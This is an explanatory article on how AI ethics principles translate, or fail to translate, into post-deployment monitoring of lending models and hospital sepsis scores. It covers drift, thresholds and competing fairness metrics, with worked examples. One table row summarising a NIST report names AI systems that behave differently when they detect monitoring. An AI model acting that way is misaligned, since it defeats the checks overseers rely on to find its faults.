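# From AI Ethics Principles to Real-Time Monitoring in Finance and Healthcare

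## AI ethics principles and what it means to monitor a deployed system

AI ethics principles are general statements of values, such as fairness, safety or transparency, that governments, companies and professional bodies publish to guide the people who build and use artificial intelligence. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once it is in use with real people or real money. An organisation can easily publish principles without monitoring its systems. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

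A bank might use a model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default and approve anyone below 8%. The bank's AI policy requires only that the model be fair and safe. On Monday morning, the person who runs the model has 1,200 applications from the weekend, each with a score and a decision. She could check that the software stayed up, compare the approval rate with last weekend's, compare women's approval rate with men's, or check whether these applicants resemble the people whose records were used to build the model. She can't yet check whether the model was right, because nobody who got a loan on Saturday has had time to miss a payment. The policy doesn't help her choose among these checks or decide how big a difference should worry her. A hospital manager responsible for a score that predicts which patients will deteriorate has much the same problem, except that some of the outcomes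 are known within hours.

### The main sets of principles

Most of the well-known AI ethics principles date from the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Jobin and colleagues found eleven recurring values across the guidelines.

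| Value | Guidelines, out of 84 | Some of the ideas grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equality, non-discrimination, inclusion, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | Protection of personal information |
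| Beneficence | 41 | Well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No value appears in all 84 documents, and only the first five appear in more than half. Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differ on what the values mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. Under transparency, some guidelines call for publishing source code and others for telling people that AI is in use. Few define responsibility, and those that name a responsible party name different ones, including developers, designers, institutions and "industry". The bank's word "fair" could mean any of the ideas in the table's second row. Monitoring is one of many suggested ways to achieve fairness,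 along with technical standards, rights of appeal and a more diverse workforce.

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented its own guidelines, after a consultation on a draft that drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and keep control;
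- technical robustness and safety, which covers accuracy, security and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, which covers auditing and redress.

The group tested an assessment list with volunteers in the second half of 2019 and released the final version, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. ALTAI is a checklist of questions for developers and organisations that use AI to answer about their own systems, so it is closer to a review than to regular monitoring.

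Health has its own set of AI ethics principles. In September 2019 the UN's World Health Organization (WHO) appointed a group of experts in ethics, technology, law and human rights, and it published their guidance in 2021. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, later adopted the same text as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The guidance has six principles: protecting human autonomy; promoting well-being, safety and the public interest; ensuring transparency and explainability; fostering responsibility and accountability; ensuring inclusiveness and equity; and promoting AI that is responsive and sustainable.

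The last two principles come closest to monitoring. Under "responsive", the WHO experts wanted designers, developers and users to "continuously, systematically and transparently assess AI applications during actual use". Under equity, they wanted someone to watch for disproportionate effects on specific groups. A hospital that took both seriously would at least know that it had to keep checking a system after installing it, and that checking average results across all patients would not be enough.

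Though old by the standards of AI, these principles still shape policy. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) lists the 2021 guidance among three publications that structure WHO's current approach, and the same expert group has since worked on guidance for large multi-modal models (systems that handle images and other data as well as text). Financial supervisors have similar principles, such as Singapore's principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). The vocabulary of ethics is not used everywhere, however. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found "ethics" or a variant of it in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, where "safety" and "risk" are far more common.

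### Monitoring, testing, audits and incident reports

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system that is already in at least partial operation. This deliberately broad definition includes measurements made during a limited trial on one hospital ward and measurements made only once a year.

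Monitoring involves more than measurement. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri, 2024) takes from older work on software three steps for handling the readings: identify abnormal values, determine possible causes, then consider corrective action. The Monday-morning operator needs to do all three, but with a chart of approval rates that nobody knows how to interpret, she can at most identify abnormal values.

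Testing before release differs from monitoring because it relies on data the developer already has. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, testing a medical model on held-back data from its original source almost always overstates how well it will do in real use. Testing it on patients from another hospital is better, but a good result there does not guarantee a good result at a third. Similarly, a loan model's excellent record on borrowers from five years ago may not hold for current applicants, so the bank needs monitoring to learn how the model performs on them.

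An audit is an examination on a set date, usually by someone outside the team that runs the system and against a written standard. The auditor may take fresh measurements, which counts as monitoring under the NIST definition, but typically checks whether the bank or hospital did what it should have done over some past period, relying heavily on monitoring records. If the loan model starts to go wrong in February and the auditor comes in November, the auditor can establish what happened, but the bank will already have decided nine months of applications.

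Incident reporting starts when a person notices a problem and reports it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses had reported that there were too many. Many US hospitals use this model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations. The mix of patients may have changed so much that the model's performance deteriorated, or the alerts may have been accurate but more than an overstretched hospital could handle. A daily count of alerts could have revealed a surge without anyone having to complain, but it would not, on its own, have shown which explanation was right.

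### The basic terms

The *developer* is the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it on real people or money. For example, a software company might develop a credit model that a bank deploys, or a hospital software vendor might develop a sepsis score that a hospital deploys. Sometimes one organisation is both. When they are separate, the developer knows how the model works and the deployer sees what happens to the customers or patients, so each lacks information the other has.

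A *metric* is a quantity computed from the system's inputs, outputs or results. The bank might divide the approval rate for women by the rate for men. The hospital might track the share of admissions that set off an alert.

A *threshold* is the value of a metric at which somebody raises an alarm or takes action. The bank might decide to investigate whenever the ratio of women's to men's approvals falls below 0.9. For medical models, Dolin and colleagues put it as an inequality. Let $M_0$ be the model's performance before deployment and $M_1$ its performance now. The alarm condition is

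$$M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest drop the hospital will accept, which it should set according to what would matter clinically. If the model was 85% accurate at the start and $\tau$ is five percentage points, then accuracy below 80% is a reason to act, once a statistical test has made chance an unlikely explanation.

This is different from the cut-off inside the model, such as the bank's 8% default risk, which determines what happens to one applicant. Results can get worse even when that cut-off stays the same. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives a worked example with a model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and a cut-off of 10% sepsis risk. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in its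 original period, although neither the model nor the cut-off had changed. A hospital would find those eight extra errors only if it had a metric for them.

Counting a system's errors requires an *outcome label*, the later fact that shows whether a prediction was right. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower defaulted. For a sepsis score, it is whether a doctor confirmed sepsis. Labels can be slow or expensive to get, and some never become available.

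*Data drift* is a change in a model's inputs from those its developer used to build or test it. A bank that launches a phone app may start to attract younger applicants with short credit histories. In medicine, *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic. Models trained on the earlier codes did worse from 2020 onwards because the mix of codes and the relationships between them had changed.

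*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. If interest rates rise sharply, a bank's applicants may have the same incomes and debts as last year's, but more of them will fail to repay, and a model trained when rates were low will underestimate their risk. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives a medical example. Doctors order a blood test for lactate when they suspect sepsis, so a model can learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital then adopts a policy of ordering the test more often, the share of patients with an order who have sepsis might fall from 30 in 100 to 5 in 100 (the figures are invented), but the model will keep raising alerts.

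If $x$ is the inputs and $y$ is the outcome, data drift is a change in $p(x)$, how common each kind of case is, and concept drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, how likely the outcome is for a given kind of case. Both can happen at once in a hospital, although textbook definitions hold one fixed while the other changes. In the lactate example, orders became more common and each order became less predictive of the outcome. Dolin and colleagues also distinguish label shift, in which the outcome itself becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. The operator can see data drift in this morning's applications, but she generally can't see concept drift until outcome labels come in.

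### How fast is fast enough

Kemell and colleagues note that operators watch some metrics continuously, such as whether the system is up and how much computing power it uses, and measure others only when they train or release a new version of the model. The ladder below is a rough guide to how often different checks run. The checks are illustrative, and no standard fixes the intervals.

| Speed | A check in lending | A check in medicine | What it can still change |
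|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Hold an application with a missing or impossible income | Withhold a risk score when the feed of vital signs has stopped | The decision now under way |
| Daily | Compare yesterday's approvals and mix of applicants with the usual pattern | Count alerts on each ward | Tomorrow's decisions |
| Monthly | Compare approval rates between groups; look at early missed payments | Compare scores with confirmed diagnoses, group by group | The cut-off or the version of the model |
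| Yearly | Review defaults on the past year's loans | Review whether patients did better with the score in use | Whether to keep the system at all |

Only the top row is real-time monitoring in the strict sense, meaning monitoring fast enough to change or stop the decision in progress. A bank whose dashboard refreshes every second still has only weekly monitoring if the dashboard's owner checks it once a week.

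Checking a metric more often can also make it less informative, because small samples are noisy. Suppose 30 women apply to the bank on an ordinary day and it approves 60% of women over the long run. Chance alone will typically move the daily rate about nine percentage points up or down, since $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 30} \approx 0.09$. Over a month, with 900 applicants, this variation shrinks to less than two points. An operator who checks the approval rate for women every day will either react to noise or learn to ignore the number, and she won't be able to see a real gap of four points until she looks at the month. A missing income field, by contrast, can be detected without statistics and is worth catching at once.

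### Why finance and healthcare count as high-risk

Decisions in finance and healthcare can have serious consequences. A refused mortgage can settle where a family lives, and a missed case of sepsis can kill. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that it generated alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations at one large academic centre. *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, in which the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC) summarises a WHO review, reports that most of the EU's 27 member states already deploy AI tools in clinical settings. At this scale, even a small error in a model affects many people.

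It is hard for people to notice when a deployed system treats them unequally. A rejected applicant sees only her own decision, not the other 1,199, so she cannot tell whether the bank turned down similar men. A patient may not know that a score exists. Detecting this kind of unequal treatment requires comparing many decisions, and often only the deployer has the data to do that.

Both sectors also had supervisors long before they had machine learning. Bank examiners already ask how a lender's models work, and medical regulators track the safety of devices after sale, so both have the authority to demand monitoring records and some practice in reading them. The EU's AI Act builds on this by classing credit scoring of individuals and much medical-device software as high-risk. However, supervision of a sector does not guarantee rules for the AI used in it. *UN calls for legal safeguards for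 AI in healthcare* (UN News, 2025) reports a warning from WHO's European office that AI use in healthcare is accelerating while basic legal safety nets for patients and health workers are still lacking.

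## Why ethics principles do not tell an operator what to monitor

Suppose a bank's AI policy requires its loan model to be fair. Before an operator can set an alarm for unfairness, she has to decide what "fair" means for loans, which metric measures it, and what value should trigger the alarm. Two people who accept the principle can disagree about each of these decisions, and the policy doesn't give them a way to resolve the disagreement.

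### From one principle to many possible alarms

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and that the bank somehow knows which of them would repay. (No bank does, but the example is simpler that way. The figures are invented.)

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 750 | 825 |
| Approved | 600 | 660 |
| Approved, and would repay | 570 | 627 |
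| Approved, but would default | 30 | 33 |

If fairness means equal approval rates, the model is unfair to women, because the bank approves 60% of them and 66% of the men. If it means that good borrowers have the same chance of approval whatever their sex, the model is fair, because it approves 76% of them in each group. The model is also fair if fairness means that approved women and approved men default at the same rate, since 5% of each do. But if it means turning down the same share of would-be defaulters in each group, the model is too lenient towards men, because it turns down 88% of the women who would default and only 81% of the men.

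A better model wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict. In the example, 75% of the women would repay, compared with 82.5% of the men. *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI* (Kurshan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that when groups differ in this way, a model can't in general have the same error rates for both groups and also make its approvals and refusals equally reliable for both. The bank has to give up one kind of equality, and it can't decide which from the word "fair" alone.

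Suppose the bank settles on equal approval rates. The operator can divide the women's rate by the men's, which gives 0.91, or subtract one from the other, which gives a gap of six percentage points. She can count applications or money lent, and she can compare all applicants or only those with similar incomes. She then needs a threshold, which determines whether the same decisions about the same applicants set off an alarm. A limit of five percentage points on the gap would set it off, but a minimum ratio of 0.9 would not. Neither would a rule of thumb described in *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025), under which the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's.

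"Safe" poses the same problem for the hospital's sepsis score. A safe score could be one that misses few septic patients or one that gives nurses few false alarms, and for a given model, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. To track missed cases, the hospital could count as caught every septic patient the score flagged before the diagnosis, or only those it flagged before a doctor had started treatment. The second metric will look worse, but it is arguably the one that matters to patients.

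Mittelstadt (2019) makes the philosophical version of this argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people interpret them through their political and philosophical beliefs and can rationally disagree about them. To turn such a concept into a working requirement, an organisation must consider the technology, its use and local norms, and it makes a new value judgement at each stage. Mittelstadt concludes that each stage needs its own justification. Agreement on the principle doesn't justify the requirements derived from it, so even if the bank's directors unanimously support fairness, they still need a separate argument for 0.9.

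There is also no accepted ranking of principles for cases where they conflict, as privacy and fairness do here. The operator can't compare approval rates between ethnic groups unless the bank knows its applicants' ethnicity, and a strict reading of privacy might forbid the bank to ask. In *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021) consider such data necessary for finding and correcting bias, and note that there are fundamental limits to how well statistical methods can estimate discrimination without it.

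### The comparison with medicine

AI guidelines converged on principles close to the four used in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The medical principles are just as general, yet doctors seem able to apply them. Mittelstadt thinks the resemblance gave the AI principles more credibility than they deserved, because medicine has four supports that AI development lacked.

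The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. The people a system affects may want something quite different from what its owner wants, so deciding what a principle requires becomes a competition between their interests.

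Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has revised it as values changed. Abuses also led to new rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison.

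Mittelstadt's third contrast is between the methods that medicine and software development have for putting principles into practice. In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies have spent decades turning principles into policies and precedents. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where people are more receptive to them than in companies with deadlines.

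The last is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise, whereas someone expelled from a computing association can, in most countries, go on writing software. Accountability matters because codes do little by themselves. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that ethics codes affected unethical behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

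These points apply to people who develop AI. Hospitals and banks often deploy AI rather than develop it, and their staff already have professional or legal duties, so the comparison needs to be tested in those settings.

A hospital has three of the four supports. The doctor who reads the sepsis score owes a duty to the patient, belongs to an old profession and can lose her licence. Yet Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that few FDA-registered AI tools come with a surveillance plan. This partly supports Mittelstadt's argument, because such plans would normally be written by the companies that make the tools, and those companies aren't bound by a doctor's professional duties. But it also suggests that a doctor's duties don't automatically extend to the software she uses.

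One reason may be that medicine's methods deal with individual cases. An ethics committee or malpractice court asks whether somebody treated a particular patient badly. A model that drifts until it makes eight more errors per hundred patients may produce no case that looks like negligence. To find the problem, someone has to decide beforehand how many errors are too many, then count them across many patients. Of Mittelstadt's four contrasts, the lack of proven methods holds up best inside a hospital.

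A lender doesn't normally owe a loan applicant the loyalty a doctor owes a patient, and much of what protects the applicant is law. Kurshan and colleagues, some of whom worked at J.P. Morgan, wrote that, as of 2021, banks concentrated their ethics work on regulated and highly visible models and took legal requirements as their main guide. Regulated models went through a monitoring review at least once a year, but banks rarely monitored machine-learning models continuously in real time. So legal accountability does get banks to check their models, at least the ones the law covers and about as often as it requires.

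The lack of an industry standard for fairness criteria can discourage teams from measuring fairness. Kurshan and colleagues report that a bank's internal model reviewers expect a development team to justify its criterion against every viable alternative. There are many alternatives, and a review can already take many months or even years, so some teams avoid ethics techniques altogether unless a regulator clearly requires them.

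### Plenty of tools, few for a running system

By 2019 researchers had noticed that the debate offered many principles but few methods. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) cited a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources for handling ethical questions. They set out to collect existing tools and arrange them in a typology that developers could search. The typology sorts tools by five principles (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability, which covers both explanation and accountability) and by the stage of development at which a team would use them.

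The tools turned out to be unevenly distributed, and it was unclear how useful they were. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) reproduces some entries from the typology. One is a social impact statement for algorithms, meant for the early stage when a team is deciding what to build. Another is a "nutrition label" that describes a dataset, for use in training and testing. The entries for avoiding harm at deployment include a policy toolkit on algorithmic accountability, a framework for buying AI and a checklist for making research reproducible. These tools might help a hospital decide whether to buy a sepsis score, but they wouldn't help it notice a year later that the score had got worse.

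The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) records that vendors have since started to sell software that tracks bias and model drift in running systems. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes thresholds with escalation paths for each stage of a system's life, though Catapang has yet to test them in practice. Users of monitoring software still have to choose which metrics it calculates.

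Rismani and colleagues searched the computing literature from January 2017 to August 2023 for ways to measure whether an AI system adheres to one of the eleven values that Jobin and colleagues had found in ethics guidelines. They also followed citations back to influential papers from as early as 2011. They screened 1,618 papers and kept the 257 that proposed such a measure. Those papers contained 791 measures, so there is no general shortage, but the measures are very unevenly spread.

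| Value | Measures, out of 791 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven values together | 79 | about 10% |

(The numbers add up to slightly more than 791 because some measures count under more than one value.)

Non-maleficence and responsibility each appear in more than twice as many guidelines as trust, yet trust has more measures than those two and five other values combined. The count probably understates the number of safety measures, because engineers test software for reliability and security without calling it ethics, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss measures not framed in terms of these principles. Their search also ended too early to include most work on large language models.

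For an operator, what the papers leave out matters more than how their measures are spread across values. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of where to set a threshold. Most of the criteria concerned fairness and amounted to parity between groups, which real systems seldom achieve exactly. Transparency criteria were even vaguer. One was that a good explanation should be "stable", with no indication of how stable. Only a few papers, which tracked energy use or carbon emissions, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring.

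Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its training data, to harm that users later experienced. This makes it hard to set thresholds. Doctors can say what blood pressure is dangerous because researchers have followed patients and seen what happened to them. If nobody has followed loan applicants in the same way, the choice between a threshold of 0.9 and one of 0.8 has to rest on convention, law or judgement.

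### What practitioners find difficult

A bank that wanted to make these choices properly would still need someone able to make them. Kurshan and colleagues list sixteen challenges for financial firms, several of which concern who controls what. They write that business units make most of the design decisions, often with little understanding of the technical or ethical issues, and the technical teams carry them out. Other departments own the data. Most of the ethics work is voluntary and done by the technical teams, which have the least power to change anything. These teams may not even be able to use the available tools, because many firms don't approve outside software for internal use.

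Some applications also lack an agreed definition of good behaviour. Fairness in lending has a legal history and a set of metrics, but it is much less clear how an ethical trading system or marketing model would behave differently from an ordinary one. The list of challenges is an insider account that draws on published research and industry surveys. It doesn't show how common each problem is, and it describes banks as they were in 2021.

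The broadest recent evidence comes from NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One of the first two had 33 people from federal agencies and the other had 26 invited outsiders. The third had 157 participants from a consortium that NIST runs. (These figures add up to 216, although the appendix also gives a total of over 250.) About 200 of the participants were experts from outside government. Staff sorted their notes from the workshops and excerpts from 87 papers by theme, and arrived at six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

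| Category | Question | Some of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Missing outcome labels; detecting drift; setting baselines and thresholds |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines; costs other than computing |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Little research on how people and systems influence each other; users who ignore surveys |
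| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Systems that behave differently when they detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Complex and changing policy; little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled metrics for benefits; harms too diffuse for incident logs; no way to follow downloadable models after release |

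None of the categories neatly matches an ethics principle. The bank's comparison of men and women could go under compliance, because the law restricts discrimination in lending. It could equally go under large-scale impacts, where workshop participants asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others.

Five kinds of difficulty cut across all six categories:

- **Methods.** There are no trusted standards or guidelines for monitoring, and much of it depends on the particular use. One participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others wanted to know what to do once they had found an anomaly.
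- **Visibility.** Developers, hosting companies and deployers each see part of the system. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and a customer may not know what data went into it.
- **Pace of change.** Vendors release new versions faster than deployers can work out how to monitor them, and human reviewers can't keep up as the number of users grows.
- **Incentives.** Customers may not pay for monitoring, and companies have reasons to keep incidents and technical details to themselves.
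- **Cost.** Monitoring takes computing power, staff time and experts who are hard to hire.

Rao and colleagues also noticed that people seemed fairly sure what they wanted to monitor for functionality but struggled with how, while most of the difficulties with compliance concerned what to monitor. At the hospital, everyone agrees that the sepsis score should keep predicting sepsis, but this is hard to check when diagnoses come late or doctors disagree about them. The bank's difficulty is deciding what its fairness policy requires it to monitor. It can calculate a ratio of approval rates in a few seconds, but nobody has said that this is the right ratio, so a new technical method would help the bank less than the hospital.

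The workshops show what informed people find difficult, but not how often each difficulty occurs. Participants' remarks come from notes, and the findings apply mainly to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. One piece of support from the literature is also weaker than it looks. To show that standards are lacking, Rao and colleagues quote Kemell and colleagues on the "strong desire" to monitor AI systems for ethical requirements and the "limited guidance" on how to do so. But Kemell and colleagues were quoting *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

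Lu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency between February and April 2021. Most worked on research projects and focused on building models, so they did not represent people who run AI in banks or hospitals. The researchers originally found that current MLOps practices (the routines software teams use to release, run and update machine-learning models) offered limited guidance. A statement in a 2026 government publication therefore rests on five-year-old interviews at one organisation. The workshop participants' complaints are better evidence that the problem persists.

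In their interviews, Lu and colleagues found that teams tended to assess ethical risks once, at a particular step in development, and then forget about them. Teams also left ethical requirements out or stated them as broad objectives that nobody could verify. One interviewee wanted a measurement that would show an organisation that it was compliant now but that its values were creeping towards the threshold. That is a good description of monitoring, which only works if somebody has already set the threshold.

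### The case for leaving principles general

Defenders of principles can reply that principles, like a constitution, are meant to guide judgement and shape later laws and policies, not to specify what an operator should monitor. Morley and colleagues criticise the lack of methods but still consider a shared set of principles necessary, because it lets people from different fields design systems together and gives them a common standard for judging the results.

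Medicine supports this view. According to Mittelstadt, high-level principles rarely appear explicitly in clinical decisions, where doctors rely on institutional policies and on precedents from similar cases. The principles had earlier given people a common language for identifying bad practice and writing those policies. He says that to succeed, AI ethics would have to produce regulation that establishes clear duties to the people AI affects. Some of this has begun to happen. Rismani and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework both emphasise measurement, thresholds and continued monitoring, although it is hard to know how much of that is due to the principles.

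A fixed list of metrics would also become outdated. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A list drawn up in 2019 for models that score loan applications would be of little use to a bank whose software now writes to customers and sends payments. Values change too, as when medicine moved from doing what the doctor thought best towards respecting the patient's choice. A metric can also prove wrong even when nothing else has changed. Kurshan and colleagues cite research showing that a fairness technique can help a disadvantaged group at first and harm it later, as could happen if a bank gave people loans they couldn't repay.

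Another problem, Mittelstadt reports, is that professionals often treat a code as a checklist, following its letter and ignoring its spirit. Numerical targets make this easier. Workshop participants brought up Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistic tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to hit a target for it. If the bank must keep its approval ratio above 0.9, it can discourage women with weaker applications from applying, which would improve the ratio without making any woman better off. Kemell and colleagues try to connect ethical requirements to metrics, but they also warn against reducing ethics to numbers, because choosing between metrics is itself an ethical decision.

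These are good arguments against giving every bank and hospital the same permanent list of metrics. Wilfley and colleagues say that ethics toolkits tend to be either too general to use or too rigid to fit a particular setting. But the arguments are much weaker against expecting each deployer to choose its own metrics. If nobody sets a threshold, the threshold is in practice the point at which somebody complains. At the University of Michigan, that point came when nurses could no longer cope with the sepsis alerts. A rejected loan applicant who can't see the decisions on other applicants may never complain.

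Mittelstadt's proposals suggest a way to make a provisional choice. He wants "bottom-up" work on real systems in companies, with visible accountability and regular review, so that local decisions can become precedents for others. The bank could write down that it will compare approval rates every month and investigate any ratio below 0.9. It would also record its reasons, who may change the rule and when it will reconsider it. The 0.9 threshold might be wrong, but after a year the bank would know which alarms had pointed to real problems, and anyone who preferred a different reading of "fair" would have a specific rule to dispute.

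## Turning a principle into a number that can be tracked

Only some parts of an ethics policy give an operator something to measure. For each of the EU expert group's seven requirements, Kemell and colleagues asked what an organisation could monitor while a system is running. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not try the scheme on a working system. The table sorts their answers into three columns.

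| Requirement | Can be tracked continuously | Checked when something changes | Design decision or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Signs that a person should step in | | Assessment of effects on rights, before development; people's choice not to face a purely automated decision |
| Robustness and safety | Accuracy; security; conditions that should trigger the fallback plan | | What the fallback plan is |
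| Privacy and data governance | Who accesses the data; data quality, if the system keeps learning | Data quality, for other systems, when new training data arrive | Which personal data to use and how to protect them |
| Transparency | | Whether explanations work; published statements of accuracy and limits | Documentation; telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Fairness | Differences between groups; whether different groups can use the system; user feedback | | Accessible design |
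| Social and environmental well-being | Energy use | Resources spent on training a new model | Where the system is used, and by whom |
| Accountability | Some harmful effects, though they are hard to measure | Trade-offs between training methods | Arrangements for audit and redress |

Much of the first column is ordinary engineering, such as monitoring accuracy and security. The readings differ in urgency. For example, a slowly widening gap between groups may mean the model needs retraining soon, but it's rarely an emergency.

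Some entries in the last column can still yield useful numbers. Redress is a procedure, but a bank can count appeals against its refusals and see how many succeed. If 30% do, it has learned something about its refusals. Other entries can't be measured this way, such as whether a hospital should use a score to ration intensive-care beds. People have to argue about that, and the answer could be no even if every metric on the dashboard looked healthy. Kemell and colleagues' warning against reducing ethics to numbers applies to questions like this.

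They divide the metrics themselves into seven types:

- data metrics, such as completeness, drift and the share of records anonymised;
- model metrics, such as error rates and differences between groups;
- system metrics, such as uptime, response time and energy use;
- process metrics, such as how often the team retrains the model or withdraws a release;
- business metrics, such as revenue and running costs;
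- user metrics, such as satisfaction and frequency of use;
- domain-specific metrics, such as the results of patients' treatment.

One requirement usually needs several types of measure. To judge whether its sepsis score is safe, a hospital would want to know the score's error rates, how many hours it was unavailable, how long the team took to repair it and what happened to the patients. The vendor, the IT department and the wards may each hold some of this data.

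### Three fairness metrics for the same loans

A bank can track differences between groups, but it has to choose a formula. Suppose 6,000 people from group A and 4,000 from group B apply for loans. The bank's model gives each applicant one of two scores, a 2% or a 20% chance of default, and the bank approves everyone with the lower score. (The figures are invented, and a real model would have many more scores.)

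| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Score of 2%, approved | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Of these, would default | 72 | 36 |
| Score of 20%, refused | 2,400 | 2,200 |
| Of these, would default | 480 | 440 |
| All applicants who would repay | 5,448 | 3,524 |

Let $G$ be an applicant's group and $S$ the score. Let $D=1$ if the bank approves the loan, $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay it, and $Y=0$ if the applicant would default.

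The *approval-rate ratio* divides one group's approval rate by the other's:

$$\frac{P(D=1 \mid G=B)}{P(D=1 \mid G=A)} = \frac{1800/4000}{3600/6000} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

Comparing approval rates requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups, so the operator can do it as soon as the decisions are made. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that equal approval rates don't guarantee fairness. A bank could choose carefully among applicants from group A and carelessly among those from group B, and still approve the same share of each. Requiring equal rates would also rule out a model that approved exactly the people who would repay, whenever repayment rates differed between the groups.

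Hardt and colleagues propose *equal opportunity* instead. People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

The bank fails this test because it approves 65% of the good borrowers in group A (3,528 of 5,448) but 50% of those in group B (1,764 of 3,524). A real bank couldn't do this calculation, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate these rates or lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money.

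*Calibration by group* requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. For every score $s$,

$$P(Y=0 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=0 \mid S=s, G=B) = s$$

Here the model passes perfectly. In each group, 2% of people with a score of 2% default, as do 20% of those with a score of 20%. In practice, the bank could check this only for scores at which it approves loans, and only after borrowers had been given time to default.

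### Why the bank can't satisfy every metric

The model is calibrated, but it turns down half of the good borrowers in group B and only 35% of those in group A. In the bank's data, the good borrowers it turns down, including the 1,760 in group B, look like people who default.

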